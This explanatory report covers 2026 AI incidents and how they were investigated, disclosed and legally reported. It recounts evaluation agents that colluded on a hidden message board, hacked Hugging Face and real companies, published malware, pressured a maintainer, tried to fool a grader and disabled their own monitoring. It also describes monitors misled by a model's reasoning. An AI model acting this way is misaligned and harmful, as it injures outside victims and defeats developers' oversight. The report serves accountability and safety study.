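# Independent investigation of AI incidents: access, payment and reporting standards

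## What an independent investigation of an AI incident is

An independent investigation of an AI incident is an inquiry by people who do not work for the company involved and who reach their own conclusions about what happened and why. An AI incident is an event in which an AI system causes harm, or acts without authorization in a way that could have caused harm. Aviation and medicine have had established procedures for such inquiries for decades, but AI has few. The most complete example in AI so far is from July and August 2026, when three outside researchers spent six days on site at OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, investigating how hundreds of its AI systems broke into another company's servers.

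These inquiries are hard because the logs, the model and the staff who set up the run are nearly always inside the company that built the system, and that company has a commercial and legal interest in the findings. An outside investigator needs the company's consent, legal powers, or enough public evidence to work without either.

### The basic terms

Both of the main cases from 2026 involve agents. An agent is an AI model that works towards a task by using tools in a loop. The model writes a command, a program executes it and returns the output, and the model writes the next command. The transcript of a run records the instructions, the model's reasoning, its actions and their results. Many transcripts from the OpenAI case ran to millions of tokens (a token is a word or part of one).

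The reasoning in a transcript, also called the chain of thought, is the text a model writes before it acts or answers. Investigators rely on it heavily because it is the closest thing they have to testimony about motive, but a model can act on grounds that it leaves out of the text. When investigators write that agents "believed" or "wanted" something, they are summarising patterns in this text and in the actions that followed it.

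A sandbox is a computing environment meant to keep an agent away from other systems. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes the company's sandboxes as isolated virtual computers in the cloud that execute a model's actions. Sandboxes are not always sealed, because agents that work on software need to install packages. OpenAI therefore gave its sandboxes a route to Artifactory, a package store it hosted internally.

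An evaluation is a test made up of a set of tasks and a way of scoring them. Companies run cyber evaluations to measure how well a model can attack computer systems, often with the usual safeguards switched off so that they can see its full capability. A common format is capture-the-flag, in which the model must break into a machine and retrieve a hidden piece of data, the flag, as proof.

"Near miss" is the least precise of these terms. In ordinary safety work it means an event that did no harm but easily could have, and an unauthorized act by an AI system that fits this description still counts as an incident. Some people also apply the term to events that did limited harm. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) is a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that studies what AI models can do and what risks they pose. In an account of its own security, METR (2026) called two episodes near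 misses. In the first, attackers stole a key and used a substantial amount of credits. Two months later, attackers probed its systems but failed to reach internal data. The stolen credits were a real but limited loss, so whether such an event is a near miss or a minor incident depends on who classifies it.

### Two sets of incidents from the summer of 2026

In early July 2026, OpenAI set tens of thousands of agents to work on ExploitGym, a cyber evaluation in which each agent must use a specified vulnerability to break into a piece of software and retrieve a flag. Many of the tasks were unintentionally impossible. ExploitGym's authors estimate that in roughly 30 to 40 percent of the tasks, the specified vulnerability can't be used to break in. None of OpenAI's models had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and OpenAI later found that 93 percent of the tasks agents discussed during the incident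 were among those 198.

The agents were supposed to work alone. Some that got stuck on impossible tasks noticed traces of other agents in Artifactory, and on the evening of July 8 one of them began leaving messages there by creating directories with long names, which other agents could read. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents used this unsanctioned message board and that it held more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of the agents later attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The researchers who spent the six days at OpenAI were Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to keep AI systems under control even if they work against their operators.

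The agents got in with Hugging Face credentials that one of them found on the public internet on July 10. The next day, agents uploaded datasets that made Hugging Face's servers leak data, and later they got the servers to run their commands. OpenAI wrote in its technical report that agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production workers, reached production credentials and limited internal data, and downloaded four private code repositories. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on July 19 and disclosed its part in the attack two days later.

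From the transcripts, Wijk and colleagues judged that the agents' attack "seemed primarily motivated" by understanding the scorer, and not by stealing answer keys. Early accounts, including The Decoder's the week after the disclosure, had said the agents were stealing benchmark solutions. Within hours of setting up the board, the agents had worked out how to generate the flag for any task. But they expected from the ExploitGym paper that the scorer would read their transcripts and fail any agent that had got its flag by an unintended route. So they looked for ways to fool the scorer, and they hoped that records of other ExploitGym runs on Hugging Face would show how it worked.

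The check that the agents feared did not exist in OpenAI's version of the test. OpenAI gives the same account of the imagined check but also names looking up solutions online as a primary driver, so the two accounts differ in emphasis. Neither account describes agents that had simply missed the boundary. Many agents wrote in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task, and some refused to take part. But of 533 agents active on the board as the attack accelerated, over 90 percent quickly joined in.

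OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, to review 141,006 of its own evaluation runs. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that Claude got into real systems in six of those runs, affecting three organizations. The prompts stated that the models had no internet access, but they did have it because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the firm whose test environment it was using. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company whose website shared a name with the fictional target, took credentials, reached several hundred rows of production data, and continued after noting in its reasoning that the system was real. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public registry for Python software, and 15 real systems downloaded and ran it in the hour or so that it was available.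 An internal research model scanned roughly 9,000 targets, broke into one company's application, and stopped when it concluded that the target was real. In its own assessment, Anthropic judged the incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of alignment (the match between a model's behaviour and its developers' intentions). It said that it was in talks with METR about a third-party review.

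### Four kinds of inquiry

OpenAI's technical report and Anthropic's account are post-mortems, the inquiries a company makes into its own failures. The company starts with access nobody else has, since it can order its staff to answer questions, read every log it has kept and preserve the systems involved. It has no such authority over outsiders, so it is largely up to Hugging Face to establish what happened on its own servers. The people who write a post-mortem are accountable to the company's management and board. OpenAI (2026) placed its review under its Safety and Security Committee and brought in advisers, including the security firm CrowdStrike, to validate its understanding of events, but the report remained OpenAI's own. Anthropic invokes the engineering tradition of the "blameless postmortem", which looks for faults in a process rather than blaming individuals. This makes it easier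 for staff to be frank, but the company still has an interest in how the whole story sounds.

An outside review checks whether the evidence in a company's document supports its conclusions. The reviewers cannot compel the company to disclose anything, and they may see only what it chose to write down. A close example is *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), although it covers a risk report, which is a company's written assessment of the dangers its models pose, rather than a post-mortem. The reviewers worked for METR and used only the text of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review but cut nothing. Reviewers in that position can catch a bad inference, but they will miss a fact the company left out unless the omission leaves an obvious gap.

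Independent investigators examine the underlying evidence. Wijk and colleagues analysed transcripts and board messages, ran experiments and spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers. They did not see OpenAI's report before publication, and confirming its claims was outside their scope. The two reports appeared on the same day, OpenAI's at 37 pages and theirs at 91 (Fortune, 2026). Like reviewers, they had no power to compel OpenAI to cooperate. Investigators in this position can request evidence and, if their agreement with the company allows it, publish any refusal. They answer to their own organizations and, through what they publish, to readers. But Wijk and colleagues acknowledge that METR depends on good working relationships with AI companies, and that worry about deterring future invitations affected judgment calls in drafting and redaction, though they stand by their conclusions.

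Only an official inquiry can compel cooperation. Depending on the statute, a regulator, a legislative committee or a court can demand documents, summon witnesses and penalise those who refuse. Its members answer to the government, legislature or higher court above them, and their powers extend only as far as the law allows. Gaps in the law can matter as early as the reporting stage. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* raised the possibility that Europe's reporting rules do not cover the internal-only model that carried out most of the attack.

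Companies use the terms "assessment", "review" and "investigation" loosely, so it is safer to classify the work by what the outsiders could see. OpenAI called the work of METR and Redwood a "third-party assessment" in July and an "independent investigation" in August. Anthropic discussed a "review" with METR that was to include all the transcripts and a chance to sample from the relevant models, which would make it an investigation in substance. According to The Decoder's summary, METR proposed that independent researchers should ideally conduct the investigation of a serious incident, or at least review it.

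### Investigating an incident and testing a model

All of these inquiries examine something that has already happened, whereas testing before release estimates what a model could do or would tend to do once people use it. Evaluators design the tasks, run the model under conditions they control, and can repeat a test if the result is unclear. Investigators have the records of an event that nobody planned, and they may be unable to query the model. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI deactivated and encrypted the research model that had driven it, and Wijk and colleagues could not query it.

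Testing AI models and investigating incidents are easy to confuse because the same organizations do both, or have the skills for both. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models for dangerous capabilities, has also published an incident report on unsanctioned agent behaviour during cyber testing. Transluce is a nonprofit laboratory that builds tools for examining how AI models behave and what happens inside them. Apollo Research specializes in studying whether models deceive their developers or secretly work against them.

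In November 2026 OpenAI signed agreements with METR, Transluce, Apollo Research and Goodfire to assess its models from inside the company. According to *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by the blogger thezvi, Apollo is providing a team of six for four months. Apollo will assess, among other claims, the claim that OpenAI's models have not attempted subversion during internal use. Because this claim is about the past, checking it could uncover an unreported incident.

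### What to ask of any investigation

A reader can judge a good deal about an incident report by knowing who chose its scope, who held the data, who paid for the investigation, and who could cut text from the report.

Scope means the questions, dates and systems that an investigation may cover. OpenAI set the dates for Wijk and colleagues' investigation and agreed seven questions with them. Those questions left out how the behaviour arose in training and how well OpenAI had responded, so the lack of criticism on either point does not show that OpenAI was blameless. Who picks the investigators also matters. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports experts' concern that Anthropic and OpenAI choose who carries out the reviews.

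OpenAI also held the data. The investigators could request more, and several times they received it, but they could not search OpenAI's systems themselves. In such cases, readers should look for some measure of what the supplied records leave out.

METR is funded by donations and takes no compensation for its work, though it accepts access and free use of models, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*. Its free use of OpenAI's models was worth roughly $400,000.

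A company's right to cut text from a report can have a small or large effect. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report on the Hugging Face investigation, but the authors declared that, except where they noted it, nothing important to their conclusions had been removed. Redaction had a larger effect on METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a study of research speed rather than of an incident. According to its opening notice, METR could share its highest-level conclusions about risk freely, but Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative in reaching them.

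## How AI incidents come to light and what companies disclose

The company whose agents cause an incident is not always the first to notice it. Hugging Face found the July attack on its own servers and disclosed it on July 16. The software developer Simon Willison noted that it did not yet know which model was responsible. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer asking whether its own data was safe. On July 19, an alert led OpenAI's security staff to an account on an outside storage service where agents had been leaving files, including Hugging Face credentials. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of those credentials during its own response. It had also come across the same storage account and the address of OpenAI's package store in its investigation. The two companies concluded from these matches that they were probably looking at one incident.

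The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) discovered an incident in its own testing on July 28, when its monitoring flagged data leaving a test system through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. Risky Bulletin's *Meta's AI joins Anthropic and OpenAI in the hacky-hacky* explained that the Tor traffic looked odd because the agents already had ordinary internet access. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents in 10 of 122 runs had taken 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organizations. Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and GPT-5.6 Sol took two. In the worst case, an agent tried to get malicious code into an open-source project and used fake identities to press the project's maintainer to accept it. Sinan Can Demir, a student in Texas, warned the maintainer that the code carried malware, according to SC Media's *Student thwarted real-world supply chain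 attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent*.

Anthropic's three incidents set off no alarm. OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search for such incidents on July 23, and the first two victims it reached had not noticed anything either. Without that search, the incidents might never have become known.

Some cases reach the public through outsiders. The Associated Press's *A Timeline of Developments in AI Safety* (2026) describes how Transluce reported a series of crude and apparently failed attempts to hack the website of Library and Archives Canada. Transluce could not confidently link them to OpenAI, but they resembled activity it had recently attributed to OpenAI's agents. Much of what is known about incidents involving Meta and Google comes from the press. The Daily Caller News Foundation's *These AI Agents Are Clawing For Your Data*, a secondary account, relays a Reuters review of Meta's internal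 posts, more than 24 of which described unprompted actions by the company's Muse agent. One employee found that it had read a private message on Signal. A Meta spokesperson called the Signal cases isolated. The same article mentions an unsanctioned attempt to hack a nonprofit with Google's Gemini agents. It does not date the Meta or Google cases, so the delay before they became public cannot be calculated.

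Probably only a small share of AI incidents have been described publicly. In late September, Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop* that OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were looking into tens of thousands of security incidents.

### How long disclosure took

The table gives the main dates, all in 2026, for the five cases that have them. They come from the organizations' own reports and, for the Canadian case, from the Associated Press.

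| Incident | When it happened | Who discovered it | When victims learned | First publication | What came out | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face | July 11–13 | Hugging Face, by July 16; OpenAI, July 19 | July 20, of OpenAI's role | July 21 | A short notice, two updates, and a technical report on August 26 | 8 days to OpenAI's alert, 2 more to the notice, 36 more to the report |
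| Anthropic's first three incidents | From April | Anthropic, July 24 | July 27 for two; Anthropic was still trying to reach the third on July 30 | July 30 | A post describing each incident | About 3 months for the earliest, then 6 days |
| Anthropic's fourth incident | January | Anthropic, August | Before publication | September | An assessment of all four, with one transcript | About 7 months to discovery |
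| AISI's cyber test | July 25–28 | AISI, July 28 | Before publication, for GitHub | August 4 | A post and a technical report | 3 days, then 7 |
| Suspected AI agents and Library and Archives Canada | May 28 and June 9 | Transluce | September 28 | September 28 | A blog post by Transluce | 123 days from the first attempt |

Most of the delay came before discovery. Once OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI knew about an incident, they published something within two to seven days. AISI and OpenAI had alerts running and took days to notice, while Anthropic took months. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explains that the company monitored some high-risk evaluations, a few of them live, but generally ran automated reviews on a sample of transcripts afterwards. Delays across the industry are probably longer, because the table leaves out incidents that nobody has found yet.

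Disclosure times vary just as much for smaller cases. On July 18, Claude Haiku 4.5, which Anthropic had set to perform example tasks on randomly selected web pages, sent a false tip about an unsolved murder to a Philadelphia police website. The site marked the tip as spam, and nobody forwarded it to the police. Anthropic disclosed the incident on October 9, 83 days later, according to the Associated Press. OpenAI was quicker to disclose two internal cases, on October 3 and 6, in which agents weakened its monitoring. It published both on October 20, according to ABC Audio's *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026).

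The eight days OpenAI took to disclose the incident depend on what counts as discovery. Around May 26, one of its internal teams saw an agent using an earlier version of the message board, as well as instances of forbidden internet access. On June 27, a monitoring tool raised an alert about scanning inside the research network, and responders traced the activity to an ExploitGym run whose agents were using Artifactory as a message board. The on-call staff advised that the run did not need to stop. On July 5, after heavy agent activity had knocked Artifactory offline, responders found signs that somebody had gained administrator control of it. Counting from June 27, two weeks before the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI took 24 days to tell the public anything.

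The day after the July 5 discovery, OpenAI reported the software flaw to JFrog, the company that develops Artifactory. It resumed its cyber evaluations on July 7. Security teams have an established process for reporting product flaws to vendors, but they had none for dealing with agents that had begun to organize among themselves. OpenAI later acknowledged that such behaviour does not always fit the usual categories of safety or security incident. Its incident response leaders did not know at the time that the message board existed.

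### How a company searches its own records

A company that finds one incident has to check whether there were others, which means searching more text than its staff could read. Anthropic has described how it searched, including the part that went wrong.

The first search was the July review of 141,006 runs. Because there was so much material and Anthropic wanted to publish quickly, it relied on an agentic search, in which an AI agent decides where to look. The search missed a set of transcripts from runs that also had internet access. Anthropic came across this set in August while assembling transcripts to share with METR. It contained the fourth incident, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into real systems in January.

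The second search took in roughly 481 million transcripts, about 3,400 times as many as the first. It included everything from the company's Frontier Red Team (the group that tests models for dangerous capabilities), many evaluations that had nothing to do with hacking, records from training environments, and the logs of subagents, the helper agents that a model starts to do part of its work. It had two stages:

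1. A first scan looked for signs of internet access, such as public IP addresses and web addresses. It flagged 9.2 million transcripts, just under 2 percent of the total.
2. Claude then reviewed the flagged transcripts. It picked out the four known incidents again and found no others "of similar or worse severity".

Anthropic's July statement was accurate about what it covered, but the mistake was in choosing which transcripts to search. Searching a large number of transcripts can make a search seem complete, but even a careful review of those transcripts will not reveal that others are missing.

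The second search covers much more, but it could still miss incidents. A run that reached outside systems without leaving a recognizable address in its transcript could go undetected at the first stage. At the second stage, the reviewing model could accept mistaken reasoning from the model under review. Anthropic had this problem when it tested new monitors, separate from the scan, on the old incidents. The monitors missed the Mythos 5 case because the model's reasoning led them to classify the environment as simulated.

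The scan found the four known incidents again, but this is only weak evidence that it works. If a scan catches each serious incident independently with probability *r*, it will catch all four with probability *r*⁴. At *r* = 0.7 that is 0.24, so a scan that misses three in ten serious incidents would still catch all four about a quarter of the time. In practice the test is even weaker, because Anthropic already knew what the four incidents looked like when it designed the scan.

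Anthropic qualified its statement by severity, so the false tip to the Philadelphia police, which was less serious than a break-in, doesn't contradict it. The tip was still an unauthorized act that reached a real institution. OpenAI used a similar qualifier on July 28, when it wrote that it had not identified other activity "at the level of severity or scale" of the Hugging Face intrusion. In the same update, OpenAI disclosed that its models had used exposed credentials to get into four accounts on four other services during the incident, and a few more during other evaluations. By October, according to ABC Audio, OpenAI had discovered several similar hacking incidents.

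When a company says it found nothing more, it is reporting the result of one search. Readers can judge that result only if the company also publishes what it searched, how it filtered the material, what it counted as serious and how often its method catches a known case. Anthropic described what it searched and how it filtered the material in some detail, and gave a partial answer on how often its method catches a known case. At least in this case, preparing a complete set of transcripts for METR was enough to reveal that some were missing, before METR had examined anything.

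### What the companies' post-mortems contain

At first Hugging Face published far more than OpenAI did. Three days after OpenAI's notice, *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (Forlini, 2026) quoted Helen Toner of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, who wanted OpenAI to share "far more details". At the end of July, Fortune (2026) contrasted Hugging Face's 23-page report with the seven bullet points OpenAI had added to its notice. OpenAI published its technical report on August 26.

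The timeline is the strongest part of OpenAI's report. The report ends with a table of 69 events timed to the minute, from the first file that agents wrote to Artifactory on April 20 to the deletion of an unauthorized administrator account on July 20. However, the table omits the observation in late May and the alert of June 27, which are both in the body of the report. A reader who relied on the table alone would conclude that nobody at OpenAI noticed anything before July 5. Anthropic's posts give exact dates for the company's own response, but mostly give only the month for the break-ins. They do describe each run step by step, and Anthropic adds that the runs lasted between about 10 and 34 hours of active work.

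Both companies named only the released models involved in their incidents. OpenAI describes its internal model as comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol and trained for persistence and for working with other agents. It says a different unreleased model, which regained administrator access to Artifactory on July 19, came from the same family as Astra, OpenAI's next model. Anthropic says only that its internal model is roughly as capable as Mythos 5.

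The companies differ most in how much of the agents' text they published. OpenAI's report contains no transcript. It quotes one early message, in which an agent asks others to upload a file, and illustrates another kind of message with an example it labels hypothetical. In July Anthropic promised a lightly redacted transcript of the run in which Mythos 5 published a malicious package, and it has since released one. Outside researchers can now check Anthropic's reading of that run against the transcript, but for OpenAI's agents the public has to rely on OpenAI and on the investigators from METR and Redwood Research.

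Both companies published unflattering findings about the causes. OpenAI blames a combination of impossible tasks, persistent models and messages from other agents. It also reviewed its training runs and found that cheating, probing of the surrounding infrastructure and the more serious kinds of unauthorized communication had all become more common as training went on, and that training had rewarded some of this behaviour. Anthropic found no single root cause in its training, but disclosed that it had frozen changes to its training environments for about a month in the spring and had flagged more than 10 percent of those in use for faults. It also said that some human reviewers had wrongly dismissed automated warnings about faulty environments. In its September assessment, Anthropic withdrew part of its July explanation, which had relied too heavily on what Claude wrote about its own beliefs.

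That correction shows that quick disclosure can lead to mistakes. Anthropic wrote that its wish to disclose quickly had limited the early analysis. OpenAI also had to clarify its first notice. On July 21 it referred to a "pre-release model", and a week later it said this was an internal prototype that it had never meant to release. A quick notice is still useful because victims and other companies can act on it, but it is safer to treat its account of motives as provisional.

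The sections on remedies are long and hard to check from outside. OpenAI claims that its current chain-of-thought monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before agents breached Hugging Face. It also claims that, in a new test, the models were over 100 times less prone to attacking infrastructure when they ran with the instructions and software of its consumer product. Both claims rest on OpenAI's own tests, which it designed after it knew what had happened. Anthropic made similar claims for some of its safeguards, but it also reported that its new monitors failed on the Mythos 5 run, which makes its list of remedies easier to believe.

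Each company left gaps in what it disclosed. Anthropic has not named its victims, and it has examined the January incident in less depth than the others. OpenAI does not name the storage service that its agents used, calling it "Organization 1". More importantly, OpenAI does not explain why the on-call staff let the evaluation continue on June 27, or how the discovery of the message board failed to reach the leaders who handle incidents. It wrote that it was reviewing its response processes separately, so the report omits what could teach other companies the most about management.

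### What companies have promised, and what they shared with METR

The incidents led to new voluntary commitments, most of which concern what happens inside the company. OpenAI is adding a protocol for misaligned behaviour to its AI Safety Incident Response Plan, with severity levels that trigger escalation. It aims to notify security and research staff within 30 minutes after its monitors flag something worrying. If staff cannot establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false, they are expected to pause the activity. The protocol will specify who decides on notifying affected parties "where appropriate", but it sets no deadline for telling them or the public. The Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's policy on severe risks from its models, serves here as a basis for internal review by the company's safety bodies.

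Anthropic is setting up a regular process for publishing what it learns about its models' behaviour, beyond what already appears in its system cards (the documents that companies issue with new models to describe their testing and risks). It says the process will have clear criteria for what it reports and when, but nobody can hold the company to those criteria until they are public. Anthropic has also asked every organization that tests its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to adopt a list of practices. The list covers isolation, instructions to the model and live monitoring, but it does not require the organizations to report incidents to those affected.

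A pilot run by METR gives a rough idea of how much companies share voluntarily. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in the pilot, which led to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, published in May. They gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the raw chain of thought, and to a wide range of non-public information. For the report, METR gathered cases in which agents had acted clearly against their users' intentions. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44 of these cases, including two that the four companies contributed privately, without their names attached.

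Of the other 42, METR found 18 in its own tests of the shared models and 24 in public documents. Twenty-one of the public cases came from Anthropic's system cards, three came from a single OpenAI blog post, and none came from Google or Meta. These counts mainly reflect which companies publish, so they aren't evidence that Anthropic's agents misbehave seven times as often as OpenAI's, or that Google's and Meta's don't misbehave at all. Ranking companies by these counts would make the one that discloses most look worst.

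METR graded each case on overreach (how far the agent knowingly went beyond its task) and deception (what it did to avoid detection). Twenty-five cases had elements of both, and in five the agent took steps that could have fooled a user even on closer review. METR warned that it could not rule out much more severe incidents that companies had failed to report or catch. One such incident had already happened in January, before the assessment began, when Claude Opus 4.6 broke into real systems. Anthropic could not have shared the case because it did not discover the break-in until August.

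The pilot's terms made it easy for companies to avoid sharing information. A company could withdraw silently at any point before it approved the release of its information, and it could redact or anonymize anything non-public about itself. METR offered these terms to get a first exercise of this kind started, and acknowledged that the pilot was not designed to provide robust accountability.

### Which norms are shared

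Telling victims before the public is close to a shared norm. OpenAI informed Hugging Face a day before its notice, and Anthropic contacted the three organizations three days before its post. AISI told GitHub before it published, then worked with GitHub to notify the users whom the agent had approached. But Anthropic published while it was still trying to reach one victim, and a week after its first notice, OpenAI was still informing the owners of services where its models had used somebody's account.

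Organizations have no shared deadline for disclosing AI incidents, and statutory deadlines apply only to some companies and some kinds of incident. The first notices came two, six and seven days after discovery, and each organization chose its own date. They also have not agreed on when a full report is due. OpenAI published its full report 38 days after its alert.

Organizations now normally name released models when they report incidents, even models that another organization developed. AISI named one model from Anthropic and one from OpenAI, and gave the number of unsanctioned actions each took. Companies are not similarly expected to name internal models, although an internal model drove the worst of these incidents. Unless an internal model has at least a stable label, outsiders cannot tell whether two reports describe the same one.

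Practice on naming victims varies, for good reasons. A company with a weak system may not want the attention, and Anthropic said it withheld most of its transcripts to protect the affected organizations. But withholding names also prevents the kind of check that Hugging Face's own records provided on the company's account. Anonymity also doesn't always last. AISI left out Demir's name and the name of the project he helped to protect, but Reuters later published both.

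Publishing transcripts is not yet a norm. Anthropic has released one transcript from its four incidents and said in July that it would work to release others when it could.

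## When the law requires an incident report

California, New York, Illinois and the European Union have passed laws that require developers to report some AI incidents to a government. Of the state laws, only California's was in force when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026. The EU's rules for general-purpose models also applied by then, but the European Commission could not enforce them until August 2, according to ArtificialIntelligenceAct.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

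The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), known as SB 53, was the first of the three state laws. The New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, or SB 315, use the same definition of a reportable incident. Governor J.B. Pritzker signed the Illinois act on July 6, 2026, and it takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. The Illinois act adds a reporting duty, but a company that already reports to New York will mainly have two more offices to notify.

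The EU's AI Act imposes two separate duties to report incidents. Article 73, reproduced in ArtificialIntelligenceAct.eu's *Article 73*, covers "high-risk" AI systems, such as those used in hiring or in medical devices. Article 55 covers general-purpose AI (GPAI) models that pose systemic risk, which in practice means the most capable ones. The *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) adds detail to Article 55's brief wording on incidents by setting deadlines and listing what a report should contain. Signing the Code is voluntary, but a company that doesn't sign must comply with Article 55 in some other way.

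| | California | New York | Illinois | EU, Article 73 | EU, Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who reports | Frontier developers | Frontier developers | Frontier developers | Providers of high-risk systems on the EU market | Signatories whose models pose systemic risk |
| Trigger | Critical safety incident | Critical safety incident | Critical safety incident | Serious incident | Serious incident |
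| Deadline | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for critical infrastructure or a widespread infringement | 2 days for critical infrastructure; 5 for a cyberattack; 10 for a death; 15 for other serious harm |
| Recipient | Office of Emergency Services | An office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency management agency and Attorney General | National market surveillance authority | The EU's AI Office and, where applicable, national authorities |
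| Contents | Date, reasons it qualifies, short description, whether internal use was involved | The same | The same | A standard template, published in draft | Seven items at first, nine in the final report |
| Public? | No | No | No | Publication not required | Publication not required |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million | Set by each member state | Under the AI Act, 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
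| In force | Since January 1, 2026 | From January 1, 2027 | From January 1, 2027 | Mostly postponed | Duties since August 2025; enforcement since August 2026 |

All three states also require developers to tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours of discovering that an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury.

Article 73 was due to apply from August 2, 2026, but in July the EU amended the AI Act through a law called the Digital Omnibus. The amendment postponed the high-risk duties to December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). Until those dates, Article 73 has little or nothing to cover, even if it has formally begun to apply.

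### Who must report, and when the clock starts

Under the state laws, a frontier developer is anyone who has trained a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations, including any later fine-tuning. The developer must report incidents involving its own models even if someone else was running them. If AISI's tests of Claude Mythos 5 had produced a reportable incident, Anthropic, not AISI, would have had to report it.

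Small frontier developers must report too, but under all three laws only developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue can be penalized for failing to report. Even for a company just above that threshold, California's maximum penalty is about 0.2 percent of annual revenue.

States count the reporting deadline from different points. California gives a developer 15 days from "discovering" a critical safety incident. New York and Illinois give 72 hours from when the developer has learned enough to reasonably believe that one has occurred. Under that standard, a developer can't extend the deadline by delaying its conclusion, which matters when an alert takes weeks to reach the people who can interpret it.

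What the company must then write varies far more than the deadlines do. The states ask for the few items in the table, and a paragraph might be enough. The *Code of Practice for GPAI* asks for much more:

- The first report gives the dates, the harm and its victims, the chain of events, the model involved, the material available on the model's role, the company's response, and what it recommends that the authorities do.
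- While the incident remains unresolved, the company updates its report at least every four weeks.
- The final report is due within 60 days of the incident's resolution. It adds a root cause analysis, covering the inputs and outputs that led to the incident and any safeguards that failed, and any related patterns the company has detected, such as data on near misses.

The Code defines a near miss as a situation in which a serious incident could have happened but didn't. A company has to include related near misses when it reports a serious incident, but it doesn't have to report a near miss on its own.

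### What counts as a reportable incident

In the three states, a critical safety incident is any one of the following:

1. Unauthorized access to a frontier model's weights (the numbers it learned in training), or their alteration or removal, that results in death or bodily injury.
2. Harm from a catastrophic risk that has come true.
3. Loss of control of a frontier model that causes death or bodily injury.
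4. A frontier model's use of deception against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring. This must happen outside an evaluation designed to elicit that behaviour, and in a way that demonstrates "materially increased catastrophic risk".

A "catastrophic risk" is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute, in a single incident, to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The model must do so by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, by carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or by evading the control of its developer or user.

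The EU's definition of a serious incident has a lower threshold. As the vendor Standard Intelligence paraphrases it, an incident qualifies if it directly or indirectly leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, an infringement of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment.

### The Hugging Face incident as a test case

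The table applies each definition to what OpenAI's agents did, as though all of the laws had been in force in July 2026.

| Definition | How the incident compares | Result |
|---|---|---|
| States: weights accessed, altered or removed, with death or injury | No known death or injury | Fails |
| States: catastrophic harm | Nothing close to 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage | Fails |
| States: loss of control, with death or injury | OpenAI lost control of the agents, but they physically hurt nobody | Fails |
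| States: deception to subvert controls | The agents hid their actions and compromised OpenAI's own systems | Unclear, but probably qualifies |
| EU, Article 73 | The agents were not a high-risk system on the market | Fails |
| EU, Code of Practice | A cyberattack, but with uncertain harm and mostly by an internal prototype | Unclear |

Whether the states would require a report therefore depends entirely on the deception test. The agents used deception. A New York Times article republished by The Indian Express reports that they tried to keep their hacking plans secret and worked out how to cover up the evidence. They also looked for ways to fool the scorer. But the transcript check they tried to defeat did not exist, and it is debatable whether a model can subvert monitoring that its developer never set up.

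The agents' actions against OpenAI itself make a stronger case. They took administrator control of Artifactory, got into a cluster of OpenAI's computers and obtained secret keys. Buck Shlegeris, the chief executive of Redwood Research, argued in the same article that this was probably more important for judging the incident's severity. OpenAI let the outside researchers study only one week, and much of this activity happened at other times, so the part of the incident most relevant to the legal question has had the least independent scrutiny.

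A reportable deception must also demonstrate materially increased catastrophic risk, and none of the three statutes defines how large an increase is material. Hundreds of agents joined an unauthorized cyberattack, many of them after noting that it was outside their task. This seems to be good evidence that similar agents could do much greater damage, so the incident probably meets the test. But a company could conclude the opposite in good faith, and the company decides first.

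#### Is death or injury required?

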